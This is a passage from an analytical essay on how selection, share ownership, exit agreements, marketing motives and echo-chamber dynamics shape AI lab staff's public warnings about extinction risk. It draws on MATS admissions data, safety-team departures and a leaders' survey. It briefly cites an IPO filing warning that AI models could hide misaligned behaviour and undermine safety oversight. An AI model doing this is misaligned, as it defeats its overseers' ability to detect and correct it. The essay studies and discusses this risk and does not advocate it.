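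Reports about colleagues, such as Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers are more frightened than they sound in the press, could in principle be better evidence, because one employee may have talked to hundreds of others. But people tend to confide in those they expect to sympathise. An engineer who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to say so to a colleague who is visibly upset about it, so a worried person will get an exaggerated impression of how worried others are.

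Leaks offer a partial check on Coxon's claim about executives. In one case, Altman's remark to staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals was close to what he said publicly when he backed Dario Amodei's 12 September call for slower progress. But a staff meeting at a company of thousands isn't very private, and Altman must have expected his words to get out (Bloomberg reported them before the Times did).

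### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

How many people speak out depends on what they could lose as well as on what they believe. Many staff own shares, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed for one confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October at a value that could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion at a later date. At a value of $2 trillion, a hypothetical employee who owned a thousandth of one per cent of the company would have $20 million in shares. If public alarm cut the share price by 1%, she would lose $200,000. But she might think the alarm would raise the price by making the product sound powerful. Share ownership therefore gives staff a strong interest in what the public hears,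 without clearly favouring either warnings or reassurance.

Confidentiality terms are more one-sided. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the whistleblower organisation, OpenAI's exit agreements had barred more than 500 former employees from ever criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. A former employee who thought the dangers were exaggerated could say so without breaking the agreement, but one who thought OpenAI was reckless could not. While those terms applied, the public was bound to hear too little from former OpenAI staff who were worried.

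Concern for their reputation probably once kept researchers quiet and now encourages them to speak. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, told the Times that people had long kept quiet because they feared being seen as too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". ControlAI lobbies for AI regulation, so he has an interest in saying that many more people agree in private. The timing fits his account. Hubinger spoke on the day of Coxon's posts and Kirsch three days later, and they are unlikely to have formed their opinions that week. The number of public warnings can jump when speaking becomes easier, even if nobody changes their mind. On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, tried to make it easier still by announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments.

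Sceptics have a different reason to stay silent, as they have nothing urgent to report. An employee who expects AI to go reasonably well won't resign over it, and few newspapers would cover a post saying so. By the middle of September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, while Bremmer's doubtful reply had about 20,000. Replies usually get far fewer views than the posts they answer, but the gap still suggests that little of the doubt reached the public. Exit agreements and share ownership may therefore have hidden some of the alarm, while a lack of news interest may have hidden some of the scepticism. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

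### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or, as Axios puts it, "a calculated dose of fear marketing from Anthropic" a few weeks before its IPO. Ghaffary lists the usual versions of this suspicion, in which leaders warn of doom to advertise how capable their products are, to present themselves as the best people to handle the technology, or to bring about regulation that suits the biggest companies. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Sara Hooker reminded NDTV that Altman had thought GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint, too dangerous to release. She thinks the talk of slowing down is largely about which big companies get to set the pace for everyone else.

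TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Coxon as writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". A marketer would write the same, so his denial doesn't help show whether it was one. A more useful question is what the statements would look like if they were marketing.

Hubinger said that his employer had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, and Coxon called it irresponsible. An advertisement would presumably say that the product is powerful and that it is safe with this company. Anthropic's official reply to the affair, which mentions "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", reads much more like an advertisement.

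If the fear were only for show, staff should be calmer in private. The chat messages the Times saw suggest the opposite, at least for the people who wrote them. These messages are probably the best evidence against the marketing explanation, because they are the hardest to stage.

The warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The published researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, most of whom have no financial stake in Anthropic, gave medians of 5% to 10%. All of these estimates predate Anthropic's IPO.

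Defenders of the labs often add that other companies heavily invested in AI play the danger down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the predictions exaggerated and irresponsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence arriving. This is a good answer to Ball's claim about the industry as a whole, but a weaker one to a suspicion about Anthropic in particular, because Nvidia and Anthropic could both be saying what suits them. Nvidia earns more when everyone builds as fast as possible, while Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab.

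The timing of Coxon's posts supports neither side. They came shortly before Anthropic's planned IPO, but also less than two months after the Hugging Face hack, which he told the Times had added to his fears. Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that models used for coding, research and safety evaluations could hide misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). Investors can sue over misleading statements, which discourages hype in a filing but also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so the warning reveals little about what staff believe.

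Like Steven Sinofsky in his comments on the July letter, Hooker asks why leaders who control the technology don't act on their fears. She says nobody can demand a halt while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to carry on. The leaders' record is mixed. OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its development and paused some training over safety concerns, but it also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release.

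Marketing may explain something about a company's motives without explaining what its employees believe. A company that gains from being seen as worried has little reason to discipline Hubinger for his post, while a company whose chief executive complains about talk of doom gives its staff reason to keep their worries to themselves. The public would then hear far more alarm from Anthropic than from Meta even if the staff of both felt the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in her Palisade interview that viewers should certainly distrust her, because the lab pays her. Her pay is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether she would sound more or less worried if somebody else paid her.

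## How are people selected into safety work, and who leaves?

Many safety researchers worried about AI before any lab paid them. That concern can affect whether people hear of the field, train for it, apply, get a job and stay. A safety team may therefore differ from the rest of its company for reasons unrelated to what its members learned at work. But some of these steps keep worried people out of the companies altogether.

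### The route into a safety team

The effective altruism movement has long steered people towards AI safety. One of its best-known organisations, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and runs a job board with posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which it has described as "handpicked" to help readers work on the world's most pressing problems. People who look for work there already want a job that does good, and they find AI safety among the causes that the editors rank highly. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety staff arrived this way. The route probably matters less than it used to, since people can now come across the idea that AI could kill everyone without knowing any effective altruists.

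The training stage is much better documented, thanks to MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), the fellowship through which Field and colleagues found some of their interviewees. Its main programme lasts 12 weeks, and its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 350 people, compared with the LessWrong tally of about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. The two figures use different definitions, but MATS is clearly one of the main routes into the field.

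MATS is hard to get into. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 reached the final stage, in which mentors review applications. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, received offers.

The MATS application form asked people to rank the risks of AI. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order, to find out whether applicants were in the field for the right reasons. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares those scores with the mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth by score, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The top fifth made up 19% of applicants and, by my arithmetic from the published figures, about 34% of those whom mentors ranked.

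This is the closest thing AI safety has to a measured filter on beliefs, but the score doesn't measure how worried applicants are about AI. Applicants who have read widely about AI risk can guess which order the organisers prefer, and they may also be better researchers. Most of the effect arose before mentors saw any applications, at stages where a language model graded research and technical skills, which suggests that ability explains part of it. A random applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a random unranked one about 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The same figure for the number of AI safety activities that applicants listed was only about 53%, which counts against the idea that MATS simply admits insiders.

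Connections in the field did help applicants. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation carried more weight than any other type. It also recommended keeping the risk-ranking question as a low-effort screen for the next cohort. People already in the field also help choose the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows in total, when it expected to accept 80. MATS chose among the mentors by gathering opinions from people in what it calls the AI existential safety field, which presumably excluded researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction.

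The funding also comes from a small group. MATS credits Coefficient Giving (which supported AI Impacts under its former name, Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with keeping its programmes going. These funders can shape the field by paying for training in the problems they consider most serious, even if they never ask applicants about extinction.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what employers look for. Senior researchers had little time to supervise anyone, so employers wanted people who needed little guidance. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or praise from a colleague who had worked with them. At frontier companies, outsiders from fellowships could get safety research posts if they had particular expertise or "strong mission alignment", but the companies mostly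 used their own engineers to build safety measures into products.

Engineers who transfer to a safety team from elsewhere in the company have been screened for their beliefs only as much as any other employee. Safety teams may therefore contain two rather different groups, and the researchers, who publish papers and give interviews, have probably been through more screening than the engineers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly companies test commitment to their mission. An interviewer who asks why a candidate wants to work on safety will favour people who share the company's concerns, but also people who have learned how to talk about them.

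Newcomers without contacts have few openings. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 24 credited connections they had made on the programme and 21 credited a reference from their mentor, though 32 credited better research or technical skills. The respondents were volunteers, and things had gone well for most of them.

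People who train in safety don't always join a safety team. In an earlier survey, two MATS alumni described their work as pretraining at Anthropic, the job that Coxon later held. Safety training therefore also places a few concerned people among other company staff.

### What a filter does to the numbers

Suppose that 10% of the people qualified for safety work are highly concerned about AI, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a safety team. Out of 1,000 qualified people, 100 are highly concerned and 900 are not. If 5% of the 100 and 1% of the 900 join, the team has 14 members, of whom 5, or about 36%, are highly concerned. If the highly concerned are instead twenty times as likely to join, they make up 20 of 29 members, or about 69%.

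In general, if *p* is the concerned share of qualified people and *k* is how many times likelier they are to join, the concerned share of the team is

*s* = *k·p* / (*k·p* + 1 − *p*)

This is the formula for uneven survey responses, rearranged to give the share among those who got in. The middle column below applies it to the example, and the last column works backwards from a team in which 70% are highly concerned.

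| How likely concerned people are to join, compared with others | Concerned share of the team, if 10% of qualified people are concerned | Concerned share of qualified people, if 70% of the team is concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% | 70% |
| Twice as likely | 18% | 54% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% | 32% |
| 20 times as likely | 69% | 10% |

If 70% of a safety team is highly concerned, an outsider can't tell from that figure alone whether most qualified people are concerned or only one in ten. The figure depends on both how common concern is among qualified people and how strongly selection into the team favors concerned people. Estimating either one requires separate evidence about the other.

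Several mild filters can produce a factor of 20 because their effects multiply. If concerned people are 1.5 times as likely as others to get through each of four stages (hearing of the field, training, applying and being hired), they are about five times as likely to get through all four. If they are a little over twice as likely to get through each stage, the combined factor is 20. In the MATS data, mentors ranked the top fifth of applicants about 2.2 times as often as everyone else, so a factor of two per stage is not far-fetched, even if some of that 2.2 reflects skill.

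Outside surveys can help estimate how strongly safety teams filter for worried researchers. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 90% of a safety team would say the same, and that the team was drawn from published researchers like those surveyed. Worried researchers would then be about nine times as likely as others to end up on the team. If they were also three times as likely to answer the survey, the true share of worried researchers would be 26%, and the filter would rise from about nine to about 26.

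The formula wrongly treats opinions as fixed. Safety researchers run tests that other staff may never see, and the results may have made some of them worried. That part of their concern would be evidence about the risk, but the formula would count it as selection.

### People who stay away and people who don't mind

Some people who are very worried about AI refuse to work at the labs. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good. He thinks that their methods can't keep up with the systems other engineers are scaling, and that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them. He adds that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers and reassure politicians.

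Ellen also objected to the lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. A staff member replied that the organisation disagreed, and that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Such advice sends people who are worried about AI into the rest of the company, which narrows the gap in views between safety teams and their colleagues.

Other participants in that discussion thought refusal would backfire, because someone less concerned would take the job. One added that colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who warns of extinction, but would find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer. Ellen replied that one person's refusal may change little, but a whole community refusing openly would show the public that it doesn't condone the race.

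An OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao wrote, in a LessWrong discussion of Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, that many people who take extinction risk seriously "just refuse to join" OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. Many of those who do join have other motives, such as wanting to achieve something great in machine learning, loving to write code, or feeling part of something important. For most people, leogao added, a job is just a job, and the average employee at Waymo, the self-driving car company, probably has no extremely strong beliefs about the future of self-driving.

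In the same comment, leogao guessed that "the vast majority" of OpenAI's staff don't regard existential risk from AI as serious. Estimates like this from inside a company are rare, and most of the public statements suggest the opposite. But this is one person's guess, apparently made when GPT-5 was OpenAI's current model, and the Hugging Face attack may have changed some minds since. William Saunders, who left OpenAI's safety staff in 2024, has said a lot of people there thought something dangerous could be three years away, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Both accounts could be true, because a hundred people would seem like a lot to a colleague and still be a small minority of the company.

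Refusals can leave a company with a smaller share of concerned people than the pool it hires from. In the 10% example, if concerned people are half as likely as others to accept a job outside the safety team, they would make up 5.3% of the other staff. If the safety team is 4% of the company and 36% of the team is concerned, then 6.5% of the whole company is concerned. Generalising from the safety team would overstate concern at the company more than fivefold, and generalising from the company would understate concern among qualified people.

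Some people's refusal to work at AI companies probably affects the makeup of safety teams too. People who are nearly certain that advanced AI will end in disaster are unlikely to take a job at a company that builds it. Those who accept are worried enough to choose safety work but hopeful enough to think it can succeed inside a lab, so they may be less alarmed than safety researchers elsewhere.

### Sorting between companies

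Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, finds some support for the idea that firms known for social responsibility can attract more motivated and cooperative staff while paying less, and that the lower pay puts off less responsible applicants. She warns that research on the subject is at an early stage.

Anthropic fits the first half of this theory. Former OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about governance founded the company, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, and it has since presented itself as the careful lab. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, two of the best-known people to leave OpenAI in 2024, both went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Coxon made the same move two years later. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared with one of DeepMind's three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights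 From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

Moves like these can make the views at two companies diverge even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, 200 of them concerned. If 100 concerned employees at one company swap places with 100 unconcerned employees at the other, the shares become 10% and 30%, while the average stays at 20%. A survey of either company alone would then give the wrong figure for the industry. Anthropic's safety researchers have been selected by company as well as for safety work, so Hubinger and Marks are probably less representative of frontier company employees than a safety researcher at Meta would be.

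The second half of Nyborg's account fits Anthropic badly, because a company that hopes to list at close to $2 trillion doesn't put off people who care mainly about money. Rapid growth should also dilute whatever culture the founders had. leogao wrote that OpenAI roughly doubled in size every year until it contained "little googletowns and amazontowns" of people who had brought their old employers' habits. Sorting may explain less about Anthropic's thousands of recent hires than about the people who joined when it was small.

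### Who left, and what changed

The best count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by that August. Besides Leike and Schulman, the departures included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, having left before several of them, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks. In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record.

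Obsolete's later report *End of an Era* overstated the loss as "more than half", but 14 out of 30 is 47%. The LessWrong tally found 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI a year later, close to Kokotajlo's 16, although its compiler may have seen his figure. Nobody has published how many other OpenAI employees left in the same months, so it is unclear whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

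Hiring elsewhere in the company reduced their share as much as the departures did. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and, according to Obsolete, 1,700 by October 2024. Their share fell from 3.9% (30 of 770) to 0.9% (16 of 1,700). If nobody had left, it would still have fallen to 1.8%.

OpenAI also closed several teams that worked on safety or on promoting its mission. It dissolved the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team when the head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that another team had closed and its seven members had moved to other teams. OpenAI had set up that team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to do alignment research.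 Closing a team doesn't always mean its staff leave the company. Kokotajlo said that some former superalignment researchers were doing similar work elsewhere at OpenAI.

There seems to be no count like Kokotajlo's for 2025 and 2026, only reports of individual departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern the company's actions. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would push the company to manipulate users. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also reports that two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other, but founders leave for many reasons. Coxon resigned that September over the risk of extinction, two months before his shares were due to vest, according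 to NDTV. These cases are too few and too different to show whether departures became more frequent.

Departures can raise or lower the share of safety staff who are highly concerned, depending on who leaves. Suppose that 20 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff had been highly concerned. If 12 of the 14 who left were among them, 8 of the remaining 16 would be highly concerned, and the share would have fallen from 67% to 50%. But if concerned staff tended to stay out of a sense of duty, and only 5 of the 14 who left were highly concerned, the share would have risen to 94%, or 15 of the remaining 16. Kokotajlo's count is consistent with either case, though his own suspicions and leogao's comment about stress favour the first.

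Whether safety researchers leave a company probably depends more on how much they trust it than on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had taken a backseat to "shiny products", then went to work for another frontier company. A colleague with the same estimate of the risk might have stayed because she thought OpenAI could still improve. The views of safety researchers who stay are therefore likely to be a poor guide to how far the company deserves trust, even if they are a fair guide to how worried its former staff are about AI.

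### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

Kovarik's post extends the argument about selection from the safety team to the whole company. For a company that cares only about its finances, he argues, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, so it would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share. He then asks how a company could act this way even if practically every employee would prefer the opposite.

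One of his mechanisms is selective hiring. Suppose that the true risk is 10% and that people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If a company hires only people whose estimate is below 5%, its staff's average estimate will be 2.5%, even though they all sincerely believe their own estimates. (The spread and the cut-off are invented.) This can happen without anyone planning it, since interviewers may prefer candidates who seem enthusiastic, and worried candidates may turn the offer down.

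Kovarik's other mechanisms work on people who do see the risk. If a company replaces anyone who objects, each employee can reason that objecting achieves nothing, even though together they could stop the project. A company can also divide the facts needed to recognise a danger among teams that rarely talk to each other. He presents the list as proof that such a company is possible, but says he doesn't know how much each mechanism matters in practice.

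leogao agreed about selective hiring but doubted most of the rest. People at OpenAI don't really get fired for caring about existential risk, leogao wrote, with the arguable exception of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case was complicated. Most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Information did not stay in separate compartments often enough to explain why so many staff were unconcerned. What did shape the work was that alignment projects got more support if they improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure.

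The theory is also hard to test. If a study found no sign that a company hires for low estimates of risk, a believer could always say that the company selects for them indirectly, for example by preferring candidates who fit its culture. One participant in the discussion raised this difficulty and compared it with research on hiring discrimination, which has the same problem.

OpenAI, as leogao describes it, may selectively hire optimists, but that hardly fits Anthropic, where the head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10% and the chief executive has spoken of 25%. If Anthropic selects for beliefs, it more likely favours people who think the risk is high and that a careful company should build the technology anyway.

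If worried people refuse jobs at AI companies, and those who accept anyway tend to leave, selection has shaped the other staff who remain as much as it has shaped the safety team. When outsiders compare the two groups, the other staff's lack of concern is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

Another commenter on Kovarik's post thought he had missed an explanation at least as important as his own, which is that many employees accept the argument that a less responsible rival would gain if their company failed. That may be a sensible reason to stay at the most responsible company, but staff at many AI companies appear to believe it about their own employer, and they can't all be right.

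## Are safety teams echo chambers?

Selection can explain why people are already worried when they join a safety team. How their views then change depends on whom they talk to and whom they believe. Critics who suspect that safety researchers talk each other into alarm often call the field an echo chamber, but the term covers several faults, each of which takes different evidence to detect.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and polarisation

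In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes these two things, which people usually confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network whose members miss relevant voices because nobody passes them on, which can happen by accident. Nguyen imagines learning about the world only from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable and would keep him up to date on opera, but they might never mention that his country was sliding into fascism.

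Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders all the time, but they have learned to distrust them. In Nguyen's definition, members trust each other far more than they trust anyone else because the group treats outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and inflates the standing of its own people. To belong, they must also accept certain core beliefs, including those that justify the distrust.

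Hearing the missing voices is enough to burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader has told his followers that outsiders will call them lunatics, every outsider who does so makes the leader look wiser. A group that reads its opponents is therefore probably not in a bubble, but it may still be an echo chamber. Nguyen doesn't think distrust is wrong in itself, since nobody can check every specialist's work and everyone needs rules about whom to believe. He objects to distrusting people merely for being outsiders, whatever their record.

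Group polarisation can happen without either. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) traces the research to experiments by J. A. F. Stoner, who gave male management students twelve problems about risk. In one, they had to say how likely a new company's success had to be before somebody should leave a secure job to join it. Each student answered alone, then agreed an answer with his group, then answered alone again. In 12 of 13 groups, the agreed answers were riskier than the members' first ones. Afterwards, 39% of the private answers had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% had not changed.

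Later experimenters found that some groups became more cautious after discussion, for instance about boarding a plane with severe stomach pain. Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, and moves it most when the lean was strong to begin with. Myers found that moderately feminist women became more feminist after talking to each other.

Sunstein gives two explanations, both well supported by experiments. People in a group that leans one way mostly think of arguments for that side, so everybody hears new reasons for what they half believed. They also like to be slightly ahead of the average in whatever direction the group admires, and they adjust once they learn where the average is. Learning the others' positions without any discussion produces about half the shift.

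Groups polarise more when their members feel that they share a fate, when they resemble each other, when they have a rival group to define themselves against, and when people who dislike the group's direction leave. Safety teams seem to fit this description. But people's views move least when they have thought about them for a long time, and safety researchers have usually thought about AI risk for years. The published version of the article, Sunstein (2000), notes that discussion groups run by James Fishkin do not systematically polarise, probably because their members receive prepared material on each issue instead of relying on each other's arguments.

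The theory also makes no clear prediction about p(doom). In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, people rate how likely a product is to reach a sales target on a scale from zero to eight. If their median is six before they talk, the group will usually settle on seven. A safety team whose median estimate of extinction is 10% is near the bottom of a probability scale, so discussion might lower its estimate. The same team would rate how seriously companies should take the risk near the top of a scale, and discussion might raise that rating. Sunstein warns that one group can drift in inconsistent directions depending on the question's framing.

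### Do safety researchers hear their critics?

Safety staff at a frontier company can hardly avoid disagreement, since nearly everyone around them does some other job. If leogao is even roughly right about how few of OpenAI's staff take existential risk seriously, a safety researcher there works with people who disagree with her. A researcher at a small non-profit that exists to reduce AI risk could go weeks without meeting anyone who disagrees. The echo chamber criticism therefore fits the wider safety field better than the company teams, and most of the research also describes the wider field.

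Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased decisions, from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Randomly reshuffling the network did not reproduce this degree of separation.

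The separation is real, but its size is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller don't compare it with the separation between other neighbouring specialities, and most researchers write with people who study the same thing. They also put 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, in a mixed category for people whose papers matched keywords from both fields. Co-authorship misses some contact too, since researchers can read and argue with people they never write with. Ethics researchers are also only one kind of critic. Many of them doubt that extinction deserves the attention it gets, but so do many engineers who have never written about bias.

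In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study institutions instead of authors. They argue that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Their introduction describes an imaginary student who joins a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the forums' papers in her spare time.

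Ahmed and colleagues give a believable account of how a bubble could form. But they define an epistemic community as a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and most established sciences would qualify. Their hypothetical student also works at a technology company, where many of her colleagues presumably never read the forums. The criticism did reach the community it was aimed at when someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, where one reader complained of having trouble finding the main takeaway.

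Some people in the field agree that it is too closed. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 AI safety experts whether the community had made any big mistakes, and eight said it had been too insular. Others may agree but not have thought to mention it. Two of the eight wanted more contact with universities, pointing out that much safety research appears only on forums, where it gets less peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

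The interviewer warns that the 17 interviewees are not necessarily representative. The interviewer chose them for variety of opinion and background, seniority and ease of contact, and everyone approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, although several interviewees criticised it. One reader objected that most of the 17 worked for the labs, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy or its close allies. Another replied that "representative" has no obvious meaning here, because a sample could represent everyone who has done any safety work or weight people by their influence. The tilt towards the labs is an advantage for judging company safety teams.

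### Do they distrust critics as a class?

Distrust is harder to observe than contact, and the evidence consists of remarks. Two interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that many in the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers, on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more. That dismissal may be arrogant, but it isn't the distrust Nguyen means, because a safety researcher can believe everything an ethicist reports about biased hiring software and still think the bias matters less than extinction.

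David Krueger, another interviewee, came closer to it when he said that people outside AI, including policymakers, fill the gaps in their knowledge "with wildly optimistic assumptions". Anyone who expects outsiders to be wrongly optimistic can treat each optimistic outsider as further proof, though the expectation may be correct. Krueger's remedy was to give policymakers more technical information and convincing demonstrations, which makes sense only if he thinks they are uninformed but willing to listen.

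Some people worried about AI have explained their opponents' calm as a psychological failing. One writer who considers disaster very likely suggested that machine-learning researchers wait for somebody else to react first and think of extinction as if it were an event in a novel. A commenter replied on the same public forum that many researchers give little weight to long abstract arguments without data. Believers who accept the first explanation have a reason not to listen to these researchers, but if the second is right, the researchers are reasonable people with a different standard of evidence.

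People in the field also criticize its leading figures, whereas members of an echo chamber should be inflating their standing. In the 17 interviews, nine people complained that the community relies too heavily on theoretical arguments, above all those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to start the field. Alex Turner, who later quit Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, called one of Bostrom's claims about training AI by reward "entirely mistaken". Adam Gleave said the safety community had quite possibly been harmful for the world.

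This is good evidence against deference but weaker evidence about who belongs to the community. All the interviewees accepted, at least to some degree, that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how the community treats someone who comes to reject that idea. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate because the "rationalists" (the online community around LessWrong) wanted to work only with people who shared their views.

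Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing safety staff the same argument under different names, sometimes a colleague's and sometimes a well-known sceptic's, and measuring how much the name changes their verdict. The sceptics would have to include some with good records of prediction and some with poor ones, because it is sensible to distrust those with poor records.

### A poll of the field's leaders

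The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Attendees answered a survey in February 2026, and the organisers posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The results cover the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, and describe the field's leaders, wherever they work, rather than the companies' safety teams.

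The attendees gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Published researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave a median of 10% on a similar question with no deadline. However, the summit question did not name AI as the cause, and one attendee was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033, with the term defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people.

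The organisers also asked where the community should spend more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of a person or group using AI to seize power permanently. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional fear, was very slightly in favour of less effort.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had told them to read memos by central figures in that circle. According to the critic, the organisers then polled these guests and presented the result as what leaders and key thinkers in AI safety agree on. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and pointed out that several widely read memos had promoted the same danger that attendees then wanted to prioritise.

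An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but disputed the memos' influence. The team highlighted a few memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any. The organiser mainly concluded from the survey that leaders hold a wide range of views. Another participant in the discussion listed five camps that an outsider might lump together, among them MIRI, campaigners for a pause and an Anthropic camp that is more positive about racing. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

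Both sides can explain the result on seizures of power. The one-sided reading list may have swayed attendees, since it is the kind of limited pool of arguments that Sunstein describes, but attendees may also have voted for those memos because they already agreed with them. The organisers could settle much of this by comparing answers submitted before the memos were posted with those submitted afterwards.

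The reply is a weaker defense of the 25% figure. Nguyen gives the example of somebody who thinks the Paleo diet is best, gathers a circle of people he trusts because they think so too, and is then impressed that they all agree. The way he chose them guaranteed that they would agree, even if each had reached the belief independently. Similarly, few people who think existential risk is tiny will attend a summit on it. But this kind of selection can't create disagreement, so if the critic is right about it, any disagreement among the attendees is more impressive.

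### How much do safety researchers disagree?

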